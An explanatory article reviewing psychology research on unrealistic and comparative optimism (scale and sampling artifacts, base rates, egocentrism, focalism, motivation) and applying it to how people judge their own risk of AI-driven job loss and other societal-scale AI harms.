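# Unrealistic optimism and the sense of personal safety from large-scale AI harm

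## What people are asked about their own risk, and what the first studies found

Unrealistic optimism means expecting a better personal future than the facts warrant. Psychologists have studied it since about 1980, at first by asking students about divorce and drinking problems, and later by asking adults about hazards such as tornadoes and COVID-19. The same questions apply to artificial intelligence. Many of the dangers people attribute to AI are societal-scale harms, which affect a large part of a population or damage institutions that everyone relies on. A person can firmly believe in such a harm without expecting it to affect them personally.

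An accountant might think that a great many office workers will lose their jobs to AI over the next ten years, but not expect to lose her own. She could be right, perhaps because she owns the firm or plans to retire in two years, or she could be deceiving herself. Her two beliefs are consistent in either case, so a researcher who wants to know which explanation applies has to split her opinion into separate judgments and ask about each.

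A survey might ask an accountant three questions: how likely she is to lose her job, how likely another accountant of her age at a similar firm is to lose his, and how bad such job losses would be for society. The self-other gap is the difference between the risk people assign to another person and the risk they assign to themselves. If she gives the other accountant a 30% chance of losing his job and herself 10%, her gap is 20 percentage points. The self-society gap is the difference between how serious people think a danger is for society and how serious they think it is for themselves.

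She could easily have a self-society gap without a self-other gap. Suppose she thinks every accountant, herself included, has a 5% chance of losing their job to AI. She may still call AI job loss a grave problem for the country and a small one for herself, because one accountant in twenty out of work means many households in trouble, while a 5% chance of a bad event is something most people live with. Psychologists have a practical reason to ask about personal risk as well as society's. Weinstein (1987), a Rutgers University researcher who did much of the early work on this subject, pointed out that theories of why people protect themselves give a central place to how susceptible people believe they are.

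### Safer than others, or simply safe?

People show comparative optimism when they rate their own risk below that of comparable people, and an individual who does so may be correct. They show absolute optimism when they estimate their own risk as lower than an outside benchmark, or the later outcome, supports. The benchmark is often a base rate, the share of a population that experiences an event in a stated period.

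*Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* (Dricu, Bührer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a lottery. A player who overestimates her chance of winning shows absolute optimism, while one who thinks she has a better chance than her colleague shows comparative optimism, whatever number she has in mind. Dricu and colleagues add that absolute optimism can only come from a distorted estimate for oneself, whereas comparative optimism can come from a distorted estimate for the other person, or from both. So the accountant could be right about her own 10% and wrong only about her peers.

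People who feel safer than others rarely put their own risk at zero, and sometimes they put it far too high. Popular accounts tend to reduce all this to the claim that people think they are invulnerable, which Weinstein (1982) called folk psychology's simple explanation for why people skip precautions. Greenwood, in *Why Everyone Thinks They're Safer Than Average*, describes a study of tornado risk whose respondents thought themselves safer than other people, yet estimated the chance of a tornado affecting them at a bit over 1 in 10. The real chance of one striking their area in a given year was under 1%. They were comparatively optimistic, but they apparently overestimated their absolute risk by a factor of more than ten.

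That factor may be too large, because respondents estimated their chances "in the future" and the benchmark covers a single year. Even a small annual risk adds up over twenty or thirty years, so some of the apparent exaggeration would disappear over a longer period. This is why a base rate needs a stated period. Even with the mismatch, the answers don't support the idea that people feel invulnerable, since a person who says 1 in 10 does not think that tornadoes only happen to other people.

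### Direct and indirect questions

Researchers usually have people compare themselves with an average person of the same age and sex. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd's review of this literature describes two ways they do this.

In the direct method, a researcher asks a single question, such as how likely a student thinks she is to contract heart disease compared with the average student of her age and sex. She answers by circling a number from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, give this as the typical form. In a small experiment on health problems, Weinstein (1983) labelled all seven points in words, from "much below average" through "average" to "much above average". A negative number indicates comparative optimism when the event is bad, and a positive number does when the event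 is good, such as owning a home.

In the indirect method, researchers ask people two questions and subtract one answer from the other. Dolinski, Kulesza and colleagues (2021), in *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias*, asked people in Poland how likely they were to catch COVID-19, and then how likely a friend of the same age and gender was to catch it. Participants answered both questions on an 11-point scale from "absolutely impossible" to "quite certain". In September 2020, before vaccines were available to them, the 119 people in the control group averaged 5.65 for themselves and 6.22 for the friend, a self-other gap of a little over half a point. The feeling of safety was again relative, since people on average rated their own risk just below the scale's midpoint of 6.

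Some researchers ask for percentages. The questionnaire in *Hope and expectancies for future events in depression*, a study of depressed and non-depressed people, lists 42 events and asks each person to rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 100%, once for themselves and once for another person of the same sex. Giving 84 answers is a lot of work, but a researcher who knows the base rate can also check percentages for absolute optimism. The other two scales don't allow this, since an answer such as −2 isn't a probability.

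With two separate answers a researcher can also see which one moves. Dolinski and colleagues gave another group a newspaper-style article about citizens dutifully following the anti-COVID rules, and in that group the gap all but vanished: 5.99 for oneself, 6.08 for the friend. Compared with the control group, most of the difference is in the rating for oneself, which was higher by about a third of a point, while the rating for the friend was lower by less than half that. These were different people in each group, so one should not lean on shifts this small. Still, a direct question would have returned a single number near zero and no clue about where the change came from. (A second experiment, with videos, came out the other way round: scenes of people ignoring the rules were what reduced the gap. So the finding about what to tell people is shakier than the finding that the gap exists.)

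The two methods do not always agree about which dangers people feel safest from. The two studies in *Perceived event frequency and the optimistic bias* found that when people compared themselves directly with a peer, their optimism was greater for events they thought rare. When the comparison was derived from two separate ratings, optimism was greater for events they thought common. Some AI harms look common and others very rare, so a ranking of those harms by how safe people feel from them could depend on the form of the question.

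The size of the gap also depends on whom people compare themselves with. Dricu and colleagues report from earlier research that the gap is widest against a vague "average other", shrinks against a specific person the respondent knows, and can disappear when that person is close to them. The Polish question was about a friend, so a gap should have been harder to find.

### Weinstein's students

The founding paper is Weinstein (1980), *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*. The first of its two studies used a direct measure, in which 258 college students estimated how much more or less likely they were than their classmates to experience each of 42 events. The 18 good events included owning a home, living past eighty, and getting a good job offer before graduation. The 24 bad ones included dropping out of college, having a decayed tooth extracted, and attempting suicide.

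Overall, the students rated their chances as above average for the good events and below average for the bad ones. Each result would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The students thought they were more likely than their classmates to own a home, live past eighty, have that job offer before they graduated, and win an award for their work, and less likely to divorce or develop a drinking problem.

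Weinstein also looked at why some events produce more unrealistic optimism than others. He had a separate group of students rate each event for how probable and controllable it seemed, how much experience they had of it, and how easily it brought to mind a stereotyped victim. For good events, perceived probability was the best single predictor. Students placed themselves further above average for events that seemed more common. Two years later, Weinstein (1982) asked 100 students to compare themselves with their peers on 45 health- and life-threatening problems. They were significantly optimistic about 34 of them, and more so where they thought they had some control and where they had no previous experience of the problem. The other 11 problems did not show the effect, although people sometimes describe it as universal.

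The second of the 1980 studies tested whether people are optimistic because they think of everything that improves their own chances and forget that others have just as much in their favour. Weinstein had one group of students list the factors that they thought influenced their own chances of eight events, then had a second group read these lists. Reading the lists significantly reduced the second group's optimism about the same events but did not eliminate it. So part of the optimism seems to come from having too little information about other people, some of which the lists supplied. The remaining optimism could come from ignorance that the lists did not correct or from wishful thinking, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

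Weinstein (1983) ran a tighter version on health risks, with a control group of 31 students who only filled in the questionnaire and a group of 29 who first went through the factors affecting their own risk. He gave other participants copies of lists written by fellow students, and Dolinski and colleagues report that this was the group whose optimism fell. With about thirty people in a group, the size of the drop is hard to estimate, but its direction matches the 1980 result. Seeing other people's circumstances reduces optimism somewhat, but thinking harder about one's own does not seem to.

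The basic pattern has held up in later work, although the numbers are less striking than its reputation. Harris and colleagues kept or adapted most of the 1980 list for 102 women at Cardiff University, who answered on a scale from −5 to +5. Their average across the bad events was −0.32. That is reliably below zero and not very far below it. Behind the average lies a good deal of variety:

| Event | Average answer, −5 to +5 |
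|---|---|
| Divorce within five years of marriage | −1.25 |
| Lung cancer | −1.21 |
| A drinking problem | −0.88 |
| Being fired from a job | −0.66 |
| Being out of work for six months | +0.04 |
| Having to take an unattractive job | +0.32 |
| Injury in a road accident | +0.41 |

In the three lines about work, the students rated themselves less likely than average to be fired, no less likely to go six months without a job, and more likely to end up in a job they did not want. This may be because being fired sounds like a person's own fault, while unemployment sounds like a result of the economy. If so, the accountant's answer about AI could depend on whether the researcher asks about being replaced or about finding work.

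FORRT's catalogue entry *Why it won't happen to me* lists one attempt to repeat a related 1984 study by Weinstein. The attempt succeeded in 2020, with weaker effects than the original. The average comparison was 0.40 standard deviations on the optimistic side, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 0.6.

### What an average can show

No single answer in these studies proves that a person is unrealistically optimistic. A student who exercises, eats well and sees a doctor every year may rate her risk of heart failure below her classmates' and be right. For this reason, Dolinski and colleagues excluded everyone who had already tested positive for COVID-19, because such a person might have a realistic reason to expect a lower risk of infection than a friend.

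A group's answers, however, can show that someone is wrong. Call each member's true risk *p* and the average of these risks *m*. The differences *p − m* always add up to zero, because *m* is the average. If everyone judged their own position correctly and could express it exactly, their answers would also add up to zero. When the answers for a bad event add up to less than zero, somebody has made a mistake, though nobody can say who.

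Testing whether a group is too optimistic requires the average of its members' answers, because most people can be safer than average. Imagine ten accountants, eight with a 10% chance of losing their jobs and two with a 50% chance. The average risk is 18%, so eight of the ten can truthfully say that they are safer than average. Those eight are each 8 points below the average and the other two are each 32 points above it, so the differences cancel (8 × 8 = 2 × 32). A finding that most people think they are safer than average therefore doesn't show an error by itself. Even accurate answers won't cancel if the answer scale is too coarse to distinguish 8 points from 32, which is one of several statistical objections that Harris and colleagues raise against this body of work.

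The argument also requires that the people answering be the same people they compare themselves with, or a fair sample of them. Students who compare themselves with their classmates roughly meet this condition. But if senior managers compare their risk of losing their jobs with that of "the average worker", they could all say "below average" and be correct.

No such test exists for the self-society gap, because people's ratings of how serious a danger is for themselves need not average out to how serious it is for society, as the accountant with her 5% shows. If nearly everyone in a survey calls a danger grave for the country and mild for themselves, many of them may be wrong, or none of them may be.

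### Three harms from AI

The most familiar of the three harms is losing a job to AI. People can compare their risk with that of others in their occupation, and statisticians may in time be able to supply a base rate. AI may also do epistemic harm, which is damage to people's ability to form true beliefs, through deception, persuasion or lost skill. This risk is harder for people to judge in their own case because they don't notice when they have been successfully deceived. The third harm is human extinction, for which comparison with other people makes little sense, because whatever kills everyone also kills the respondent, unless she expects to die of something else first.

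## When a lower estimate for oneself is a mistake

Accurate comparisons average out to zero only if the answer scale has room for what people believe and the respondents are a fair sample of the group they compare themselves with. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: A cautionary note* (2011), Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that the usual studies meet neither condition, so people who judge their own risk perfectly can look optimistic as a group. Harris had already made a version of this case in his 2009 doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, with two experiments that found nothing beyond a statistical artifact.

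An artifact here is a pattern that comes from how researchers measure, not from what people believe. Harris and Hahn described three: answer scales with too narrow a range, samples that miss the people at risk, and base-rate estimates that shift toward the middle of the scale.

### Answer scales that stop too soon

In a hypothetical group of 100 workers in one occupation, everyone knows exactly how likely they are to lose their job to AI. The chance is 2% for 90 of them and 82% for the other 10. The average is (90 × 2 + 10 × 82) / 100 = 10%, so the 90 are right to call their own risk below average.

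A researcher now asks the usual direct question, with answers from −3 to +3. The 90 safer workers circle −1, since 2% is only a little less than 10%. The 10 endangered workers circle +3. The answers add up to −90 + 30 = −60, so the group average is −0.6. Researchers would usually interpret this as unrealistic optimism, even though none of the workers is wrong.

The safer workers are 8 points below the average risk and the endangered ones are 72 points above it, nine times as far. For the answers to cancel, the 10 would have to answer +9, and the scale stops at +3. Here is how the same 100 people look under four different questions:

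| Question | The 90 answer | The 10 answer | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the average worker, −3 to +3 | −1 | +3 | −0.6 |
| Compared with the average worker, −5 to +5 | −1 | +5 | −0.4 |
| Own chance minus the average worker's, in percentage points | −8 | +72 | 0 |
| Own chance minus the typical worker's, in percentage points | 0 | +80 | +8 |

Separate probability estimates solve the problem because a worker can write down 2% or 82%. If the sample is representative, the workers' own chances average 10%, they all give the average worker 10%, and the gap is zero. The wording still matters, as the last line of the table shows. The typical worker, meaning someone from the middle of the group, faces a 2% risk rather than 10%, so a survey that asks about her makes the same accurate people look pessimistic. Harris and colleagues use this to explain why students in an older study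 became less optimistic when Weinstein and a co-author had them take the perspective of "a typical student".

They also calculate an example for lung cancer, which they take to affect about 6% of people in the UK. If everyone could foresee their own future, the 94% who will never get the disease might answer −1 and the 6% who will get it +3, for an average of −0.76. Some direct evidence suggests that the scale affects real respondents' answers too. Harris and colleagues cite an experiment by Otten and van der Pligt, who found more comparative optimism on a scale from −4 to +4 than on one from −100 to +100.

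### Samples that miss the people at risk

Suppose that 5% of workers face a high risk and a researcher draws 20 workers at random. The chance that the sample includes no high-risk workers is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In that case all 20 can truthfully answer "below average", and the group's average rating will be below zero however long the scale is. The chance that the sample includes exactly one high-risk worker, which is the right number, is about 38%, and the chance that it includes two or more is about 26%. So a small sample is more likely to have too few high-risk workers than too many.

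The argument that samples may include too few high-risk people seems to be the weakest part of the critique, at least for large surveys. Samples with too many high-risk workers overstate the average risk by more than the other samples understate it, so the errors cancel over many studies. A random sample of 200 would miss a 5% minority entirely less than once in 25,000 tries, and Weinstein's 1980 study had 258 students. A larger sample doesn't help if the way people were chosen excludes the minority. For example, a survey of people in work leaves out everyone who has already lost a job.

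### Base-rate estimates that drift to the middle

People seldom know a base rate exactly, and random errors in their guesses can look like a systematic bias. If the true figure is 5%, a guess can be at most 5 points too low but as much as 95 points too high, so random errors tend to pull the average guess upward. For events that happen to most people, they tend to pull it down. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) describes a related effect. In experiments from the 1960s, people watched coloured chips being drawn from a bag and said how sure they were of its contents. They revised their confidence less than probability theory requires, and random error in their answers may be one reason.

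Another worked example shows how an overestimated base rate makes people look optimistic. In a group of 1,000 workers, 50 will lose their jobs, so the true base rate is 5%. Of the workers who will lose their jobs, 80% see a warning sign, such as a manager who has begun testing software that does the job. Of those who won't, 20% see one too. That makes 40 + 190 = 230 workers with a warning and 770 without.

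All of them believe that the base rate is 20%. They then reason correctly from that belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

- A worker with a warning puts her own chance at (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%.
- A worker without one puts hers at (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 6%.

The 1,000 workers put their own risk of losing their jobs at about 16% on average and the average worker's at 20%, so they show comparative optimism. They also overestimate their own risk threefold. If one in five were going to lose their jobs, 320 workers would have seen the warning sign. Only 230 did, so more of them feel reassured than would if the 20% were correct. If they had known the true base rate, their average estimate for themselves would have matched their estimate for the average worker.

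Separate estimates do not remove this artifact, which appeared here even though the workers answered in percentages and the sample was perfect. A self-other gap in such a survey does mean that somebody made an error, but they may have misjudged how common job loss is rather than flattered themselves.

*The effect of target group size on risk judgments and unrealistic optimism* reports that people rate the average member's risk higher as the group gets larger. Asking workers about the average worker in the country may therefore produce a wider gap between their estimates for themselves and for others than asking about the average worker in a small office.

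### Five studies that looked for real optimism

Most of the bad events in this literature are rare, and an optimistic group and an accurate one both tend to rate their chances of a rare bad event as "below average". The two groups should answer differently about rare good events. Few people become famous in their profession, so most people who judge accurately will call their chances of it below average, and the short scale will again make the group's average negative. A group with a real optimistic bias should put itself above average.

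Harris and colleagues ran this test in the first of their five studies, with the 102 Cardiff students whose answers about bad events averaged −0.32. The researchers had made the good events rarer than Weinstein's, for instance by changing "living past eighty" to ninety. The students averaged −0.46 across the 19 good events, so they thought good events, too, were less likely to happen to them than to their peers. They expected 72 in 100 of their peers to own a home and rated their own chances above average (+1.28), but they expected only 7 in 100 to win nationwide recognition in their profession and rated their own chances of that below average (−1.26).

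Across all 40 events, how common an event seemed accounted for 58% of the variation in the average comparisons, and how controllable it seemed accounted for another 6%. How desirable it was added nothing by itself, although it should have mattered if wishful thinking were driving the comparisons. The most lopsided average (−1.84) was for marrying a film star, which the students thought was the rarest event and rated as only very slightly undesirable. In a follow-up with 84 students and seven common bad events, the average was +0.46, meaning that the students thought they were more at risk than their peers.

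Chambers and colleagues, however, had earlier found that desirability still made a difference after they allowed for frequency. Harris and colleagues reply that the earlier team took the comparisons from one group of people and the ratings of the events from another, while the Cardiff students supplied both. That is a fair point in favour of the newer result, though a study of only 40 events could have missed a small effect of desirability. A separate analysis of each student's answers also found almost no effect, with an average correlation of 0.03.

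In the other four studies, the researchers controlled the risk. Everyone saw the same information, but some people judged the danger to themselves and others the danger to someone else. If wanting to be safe lowers people's estimates, those who judged their own danger should have given lower estimates.

In Study 2, 95 students imagined that they, or a fellow student called Sarah, had gone into a hospital where some of the beds were contaminated with a virus that killed 75% of the people it infected. A grid showed the contaminated beds as black squares, which made up 5%, 52% or 95% of the total, and the students estimated the chance of ending up in a contaminated bed. Their estimates for themselves were, if anything, slightly higher than for Sarah. For the three grids, the data were 11, 8 and 6 times more likely if there was no difference between the two sets of estimates than if people were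 optimistic about themselves.

Study 3 gave 389 Americans two scenarios online. In one, they estimated the chance of rolling at least two sixes in four throws of a die. For some participants, that result meant a rich, rude stranger would get $100 they had just found. In the other, a container would fall from the air and might release its contents into a city's drinking water. The contents were either deadly or harmless, and the city was either the participant's own or somewhere in Europe. People gave higher estimates when the outcome was bad, which Harris and colleagues call a severity effect. Their estimates were not reliably lower when the bad outcome would happen to them. The average answer to the dice question was 23%, while the correct answer is about 13%.

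Study 4 addressed the possible objection that nobody worries much about an imaginary container. The experimenter approached 200 people on a London campus and gave some of them £5. They would draw a counter from a bag of six four times, putting it back after each draw, and lose the money if the single red counter came up at least once. The true chance of that is about 52%. People guessed 46% on average with money at stake and 37% without, and it made no difference whether they or another player would be drawing.

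In that study, many participants tried to return the £5 even after they had won, so the money may never have felt like theirs. In Study 5, the researchers hid the note in an envelope with a form stating that it now belonged to the participant. Among the 189 people who understood the set-up, those who stood to lose their own £5 gave higher estimates than those who judged for someone else. The severity effect did not appear. The data favoured no optimism over optimism by about 9 to 1 in Study 4 and 11 to 1 in Study 5.

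These experiments make it hard to believe that people lower their estimate of a probability simply because the danger is their own. They tell us less about ordinary life, where people aren't given a grid of black and white squares to judge from. An accountant who wonders about AI has to choose what to read and whom to ask, and Harris and colleagues accept that people may be biased at that stage. The experiments also don't show that people judge correctly how their risk compares with other people's. Some of the same results would appear if people gave too little thought to how unlikely the event is for everybody else, which is a mistake even if it has nothing to do with hope.

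### What the defenders answer

In *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013), James Shepperd, William Klein, Erika Waters and Weinstein argue that the critique applies mainly to comparative optimism in groups, and that even there it is much less serious than it seems. *A Primer on Unrealistic Optimism* (Shepperd, Waters and colleagues, 2015) adds that people still show comparative optimism when researchers control for the sample and the scale. It also points out that researchers judge absolute optimism against an objective standard, so an artifact of comparing oneself with others cannot explain it.

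Harris and colleagues concede the point about scope but note that most of the research is about comparative optimism, so a critique limited to it still covers most of the field. *Optimistic bias*, an overview of the field, explains that researchers study comparative optimism more often because it is easier to measure.

The remaining disagreement is about how large the artifacts are in real studies, which depends on how much people know about their own position. If nobody knew anything that set them apart, everyone should answer zero and there would be no artifact. The 100 workers knew everything, and their average was −0.6. Suppose the 1,000 workers in the warning-sign example know the true base rate of 5%. The 230 who saw the sign have above-average risk, and the other 770 have below-average risk. If the 230 all answer +3 and the 770 answer −1, the average is only −0.08. If the 230 answer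 +2 instead, it is −0.31. Small changes in what people know, or in how they use the scale, make the artifact either trivial or large enough to be mistaken for a real finding.

A negative average on a seven-point scale is poor evidence of error by itself. Defenders have observed that optimism persists with a better sample and a better scale. This is stronger evidence, but not conclusive, because neither improvement corrects an overestimated base rate.

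### Evidence that can show an error

One way for a researcher to check people's estimates of their own risk is to wait and see what happens to them. But a single outcome provides little evidence about whether an estimate was right, and can prove it wrong only if it was 0% or 100%. An accountant who gave herself a 10% chance of losing her job and then lost it may have judged her risk correctly, because one in ten people with a 10% risk will lose their jobs.

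The check is much stronger with many people. If 1,000 workers each say 5%, about 50 of them should lose their jobs, and chance alone would rarely put the number below 36 or above 64. If 120 lost their jobs, the group was too optimistic. This calculation assumes that the workers' risks are independent, which is reasonable for heart attacks but doubtful for AI. Suppose there is a 1-in-20 chance of a product that replaces the entire occupation, and otherwise everyone keeps their job. All 1,000 workers are then right to say 5%, but either all or none of them will lose their jobs. Their estimates will look badly wrong in both cases, because all 1,000 are forecasts of the same event and provide only one test.

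Researchers can also compare a person's answer with an outside measure of her own risk, such as a doctor's estimate based on her age, blood pressure and smoking. If the estimate puts her risk well above her group's average and she says it is below average, there is good reason to think she is mistaken. Of these checks, only this one can identify mistaken individuals before anything has happened to them. Shepperd, Pogge and Howell point out in *Assessing the consequences of unrealistic optimism* that group-level measures cannot identify individuals, which makes it hard to learn whether unrealistic people behave differently from the rest.

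The outside measure has to be about the same risk, and it should account for what the person knows about herself. *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?*, on the first wave of the pandemic in Europe, reports that people with a chronic illness were about as likely as everyone else to rate their risk of infection below other people's (an odds ratio of 0.92, where 1 would mean no difference). A chronic illness may make COVID-19 more dangerous without making it easier to catch, and some of these people may have been staying at home because they were ill, so their estimates were not necessarily unrealistic. Similarly, a forecast of how AI will affect accountants in general would not account for the fact that one of them owns the firm.

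A third check compares the group's average estimate of its own risk with the base rate for that group over the same period. The 100 workers would pass, because their estimates average 10% and the true rate is 10%. If their estimates averaged 6%, the group would be too optimistic by 4 percentage points. This check avoids the problem with comparisons because no one has to estimate other people's risk.

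This check can miss errors. Honest guesses about rare events tend to be too high, which can hide a tilt toward optimism. An accurate average can also hide large individual errors. If all 100 workers answered 10%, the average would be right, but the 90 safer workers would overestimate their risk by 8 percentage points and the 10 endangered workers would underestimate theirs by 72.

### When the harm has not happened yet

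Workers' estimates of their risk of losing a job to AI over the next ten years can't yet be checked against outcomes or a base rate. An economist's forecast can stand in for the base rate, but a worker's disagreement with it is evidence of a mistake only if the forecaster has a good record with similar changes. A statistical model that predicts workers' answers from their age and occupation can't identify mistakes either, because it predicts how safe they feel rather than their actual risk.

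Researchers can still check whether a group's answers are consistent. Suppose a representative sample of accountants puts its own risk at 10% on average and the average accountant's at 30%. Both figures describe the same people, so they can't both be right. If the true figure is 10%, the accountants were right about themselves and too pessimistic about their colleagues. If it is 30%, they were right about their colleagues and too optimistic about themselves. If it is 60%, they underestimated the risk to everyone. A survey today can measure only the 20-point gap, which is the same in all three cases.

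Asking about shorter periods would help somewhat. A researcher can ask accountants how likely they are to lose their jobs within a year, check the answers twelve months later, and repeat this every year. Those who do well deserve some trust when they judge the coming year. They could still be wrong about the coming decade, especially if the job losses happen all at once after several years with few.

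## Why people rate their own risk below other people's

When accountants as a group put their own risk at 10% and the average accountant's at 30%, they have made a mistake somewhere, but psychologists disagree about why. Some think people adjust their estimates because they want to feel safe. Others think the gap can appear without that wish, because people think about themselves more than about others, know more about themselves, or focus on whoever the question is about. The explanation matters for AI because, if people are comforting themselves, the gap should be widest for the most frightening harms. The other explanations don't predict this.

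### Thinking about oneself and forgetting everyone else

A researcher asks an accountant how likely she is to lose her job to AI compared with the average accountant. The accountant remembers that she has taken a course on AI tools and that her clients trust her, which are good reasons to think her risk is low. She should also consider how many other accountants have taken courses and have loyal clients, but she answers "less likely than average" before doing so. Psychologists call this egocentrism, by which they mean that thoughts about oneself count for more in the comparison than thoughts about other people, not that the person is vain.

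She can make the same mistake without having taken any precautions. Suppose she thinks that she and the average accountant are both quite unlikely to lose their jobs this year, and write "quite unlikely" as −2 and "quite likely" as +2. If both chances counted equally, her answer would be −2 − (−2) = 0, or "the same as average". If her own chance counts for 0.6 and the other accountant's for only 0.1 (weights invented for the example), her answer is

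0.6 × (−2) − 0.1 × (−2) = −1.

She calls herself safer than average even though she thinks the two risks are equal. If the event is common and she rates both chances at +2, the same sum gives +1, so she calls herself more at risk than average. Egocentric people should therefore be optimistic about rare bad events and pessimistic about common ones. People who only wanted to feel safe would have no reason to be pessimistic about either.

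Chambers, Windschitl and Suls (2003), in *Egocentrism, Event Frequency, and Comparative Optimism*, tested this by varying how common events were without changing anything else about them. Fifty-two students at the University of Iowa compared themselves with the average student on 16 events, using a scale from −4 to +4. For each event, some students judged a short period and others a long one, such as being fired or laid off within 5 years or within 40. A separate group of students estimated that, on average, about 24 in 100 students would experience a given event in the short period and 51 in 100 in the long one.

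The length of the period made a large difference to how students compared themselves with the average, even though a longer period raises everyone's chances and so should have little effect on the comparison. For the eight bad events, the average answer was −1.21 over the short period and −0.13 over the long one, so the optimism nearly disappeared. For the eight good events, the average rose from −0.06 to +1.44. Wishful thinking may also have played a part, because students gave higher answers for good events than for bad ones over both periods, and that difference was about as large as the effect of time. But another group of students had rated the good events as easier to control, which could also explain the difference.

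Kruger and Burrus (2004), in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, paired common events with rare ones. Fifty students at the University of Illinois compared themselves with the average person in their course. On a scale that runs from −3 to +3, their answers for some of the bad events were:

| Common event | Average answer | Rare event | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
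| Ticket for driving too fast | +0.70 | Ticket for driving too slowly | −1.20 |
| Broken heart before 40 | +0.58 | Heart attack before 40 | −0.70 |
| Flu in the next four years | +0.34 | Flu in the next two weeks | −0.74 |
| Gaining five pounds in ten years | +0.20 | Gaining five pounds in a week | −1.02 |
| Car accident | +0.14 | Boating accident | −1.49 |

Students were only slightly pessimistic about common events. Their comparisons averaged +0.26 for the seven common bad events and −1.21 for the seven rare ones. The average for the common events was reliably above zero, but individually only the speeding ticket and the broken heart were. Kruger and Burrus also tested how closely the comparisons were related to students' ratings of their own chances and of the other person's. With the rating of the other person held constant, the comparisons had a correlation of 0.66 with students' ratings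 of their own chances, where 1 would be a perfect match. With students' ratings of themselves held constant, the correlation with the other person's chances was only −0.15.

The optimism about rare bad events could still be a statistical artifact. To test this, Kruger and Burrus ran a second study in which students compared themselves with the median student, who has half the university above them and half below. No more than half of a group can be below its own median, yet most students still put themselves below it for rare events and above it for common ones. This pattern appeared in all 36 cases and was statistically reliable in 29. It is some of the best evidence that people make an error in these comparisons, even though the usual scales have other problems.

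The pessimism disappeared when Kruger and Burrus compared students' separate estimates of their own risk and the median student's. Students put their own chance of a common bad event about 1 percentage point below the median student's, and their chance of a rare one about 4 points below. Having to write down a number for the other person presumably makes it harder to forget about them.

Researchers disagree about whether the gap between people's ratings of their own risk and of other people's depends on how common an event is, when the two are rated in separate questions. Chambers and colleagues found no link between how common an event seemed and the size of the gap, but *Perceived event frequency and the optimistic bias* reports a larger gap for common events. Chambers and colleagues suspect that a few events such as divorce produced the larger gap, since students knew that divorce was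 common but had never been through one. Job loss to AI could easily become a similar event, often discussed by people who have not experienced it.

### Concentrating on whoever the question is about

All these questions asked how likely the student was to experience an event, compared with the average person. Perhaps people give extra weight to whoever the question is about and would do the same for anybody, which psychologists call focalism. Focalism would produce the same answers as egocentrism in the studies above. Researchers can separate the two by reversing the question and asking how likely the average student is to experience the event "compared to yourself".

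Chambers and colleagues asked 58 more students the reversed question, which was how likely the event was for the average student compared with themselves. A longer period should have raised their answers if they focused on the average student, but lowered them if they kept thinking about their own chances. The average answer fell from 0.78 for the short period to 0.32 for the long one, which fits the second explanation. The effect was less than half as strong as in the original version, so focalism, the tendency to focus on the person being asked about, probably offset part of it.

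Kruger and Burrus found a stronger effect of question wording. When students judged the median student against themselves, their answers followed their estimate for the median student (0.30) more closely than their estimate for themselves (−0.19). Across both wordings, people still gave themselves more weight, so both processes were at work, but reversing the question could noticeably change the results for the same group.

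People may also give the extra weight to any single person they compare with a group, not only to themselves. *Biases in Social Comparative Judgments* (Chambers and Windschitl, 2004) describes a study by Klar and colleagues in which nursing students judged a randomly selected member of their group to be less likely than the others to suffer misfortunes such as divorce. Wishful thinking probably doesn't explain this result, since few people have a special wish for a random classmate to stay married. Klar and another colleague later found that people also rated a song picked at random from a set of good songs as better than the rest.

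### Knowing more about oneself

It may even be reasonable to give one's own chances more weight than other people's. An accountant knows her own job in detail but can only guess at other accountants' jobs. Say she is fairly sure her own risk is 5%. Her best guess for the average accountant is also 5%, but she wouldn't be surprised if it were 40%. The average can't be much lower than 5%, so once she allows for her uncertainty, the average accountant's expected risk is higher than hers. She can reasonably say she is probably safer than average, even though her two best guesses are the same.

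Kruger, Windschitl and colleagues (2008), in *The rational side of egocentrism in social comparisons*, expected people to be less egocentric about things they can watch others do. They asked 35 students at New York University how often they did each of 40 things compared with the typical student. The activities ranged from common to rare, and some were public (wearing jeans) while others were private (thinking about a loved one). The students were much more confident in their ratings of themselves (an average of 4.2 out of 5) than in their ratings of the typical student (2.7), and the difference was larger for private activities.

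On a scale from −4 to +4, students overestimated how often they did common things compared with the typical student, and did so more for private activities (+1.23) than for public ones (+0.65). Their comparisons also gave slightly more weight to the typical student when the activity was public. So people are less egocentric when they can observe others, but they are still egocentric. For rare activities, being able to observe others made no difference, and the average was −0.91 whether the activity was public or private. This limits how much unequal information can explain, because people feel safest from rare bad events.

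### Wanting to feel safe

In the motivational account, a person who thinks of a danger becomes anxious and looks for a way to believe that it threatens others more than her. Her thinking is ordinary, but her wish for comfort influences its direction. She might think of someone especially vulnerable, decide that her own bad habits don't matter much, or overestimate how far she can control the outcome.

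Klein and Kunda (1993), reviewed by Chambers and Windschitl, gave participants artificially low figures for how often other people did various risky things. The participants then lowered their reports of how often they did those things themselves, which kept their reports better than average. This is hard to explain as good reasoning, because how often a person drives too fast doesn't depend on how often others do. She might, however, adjust what she means by "often".

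Another experiment, by Rothman, Klein and Weinstein, is weaker evidence. They gave people false figures for the average person's risk, some too high and some too low. People's estimates of their own risk moved with the figures but tended to stay a little below them. The movement is reasonable, since anyone who learns that a danger is rarer than she thought should lower her own estimate too. Only the tendency to stay below the figures needs explaining, and egocentrism could explain that too.

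Some evidence counts against the idea that people lower their risk estimates to calm themselves. If they did, anxious people should do it most, but Chambers and Windschitl report that comparative optimism is weaker in people who are generally anxious and in people made anxious in studies. Bad moods also reduce it. Chambers and Windschitl knew of no experiment in which a threat to people's self-esteem had increased it. They add that this evidence counts mainly against the influence of momentary feelings, and that a long-standing wish to think well of one's future might still matter.

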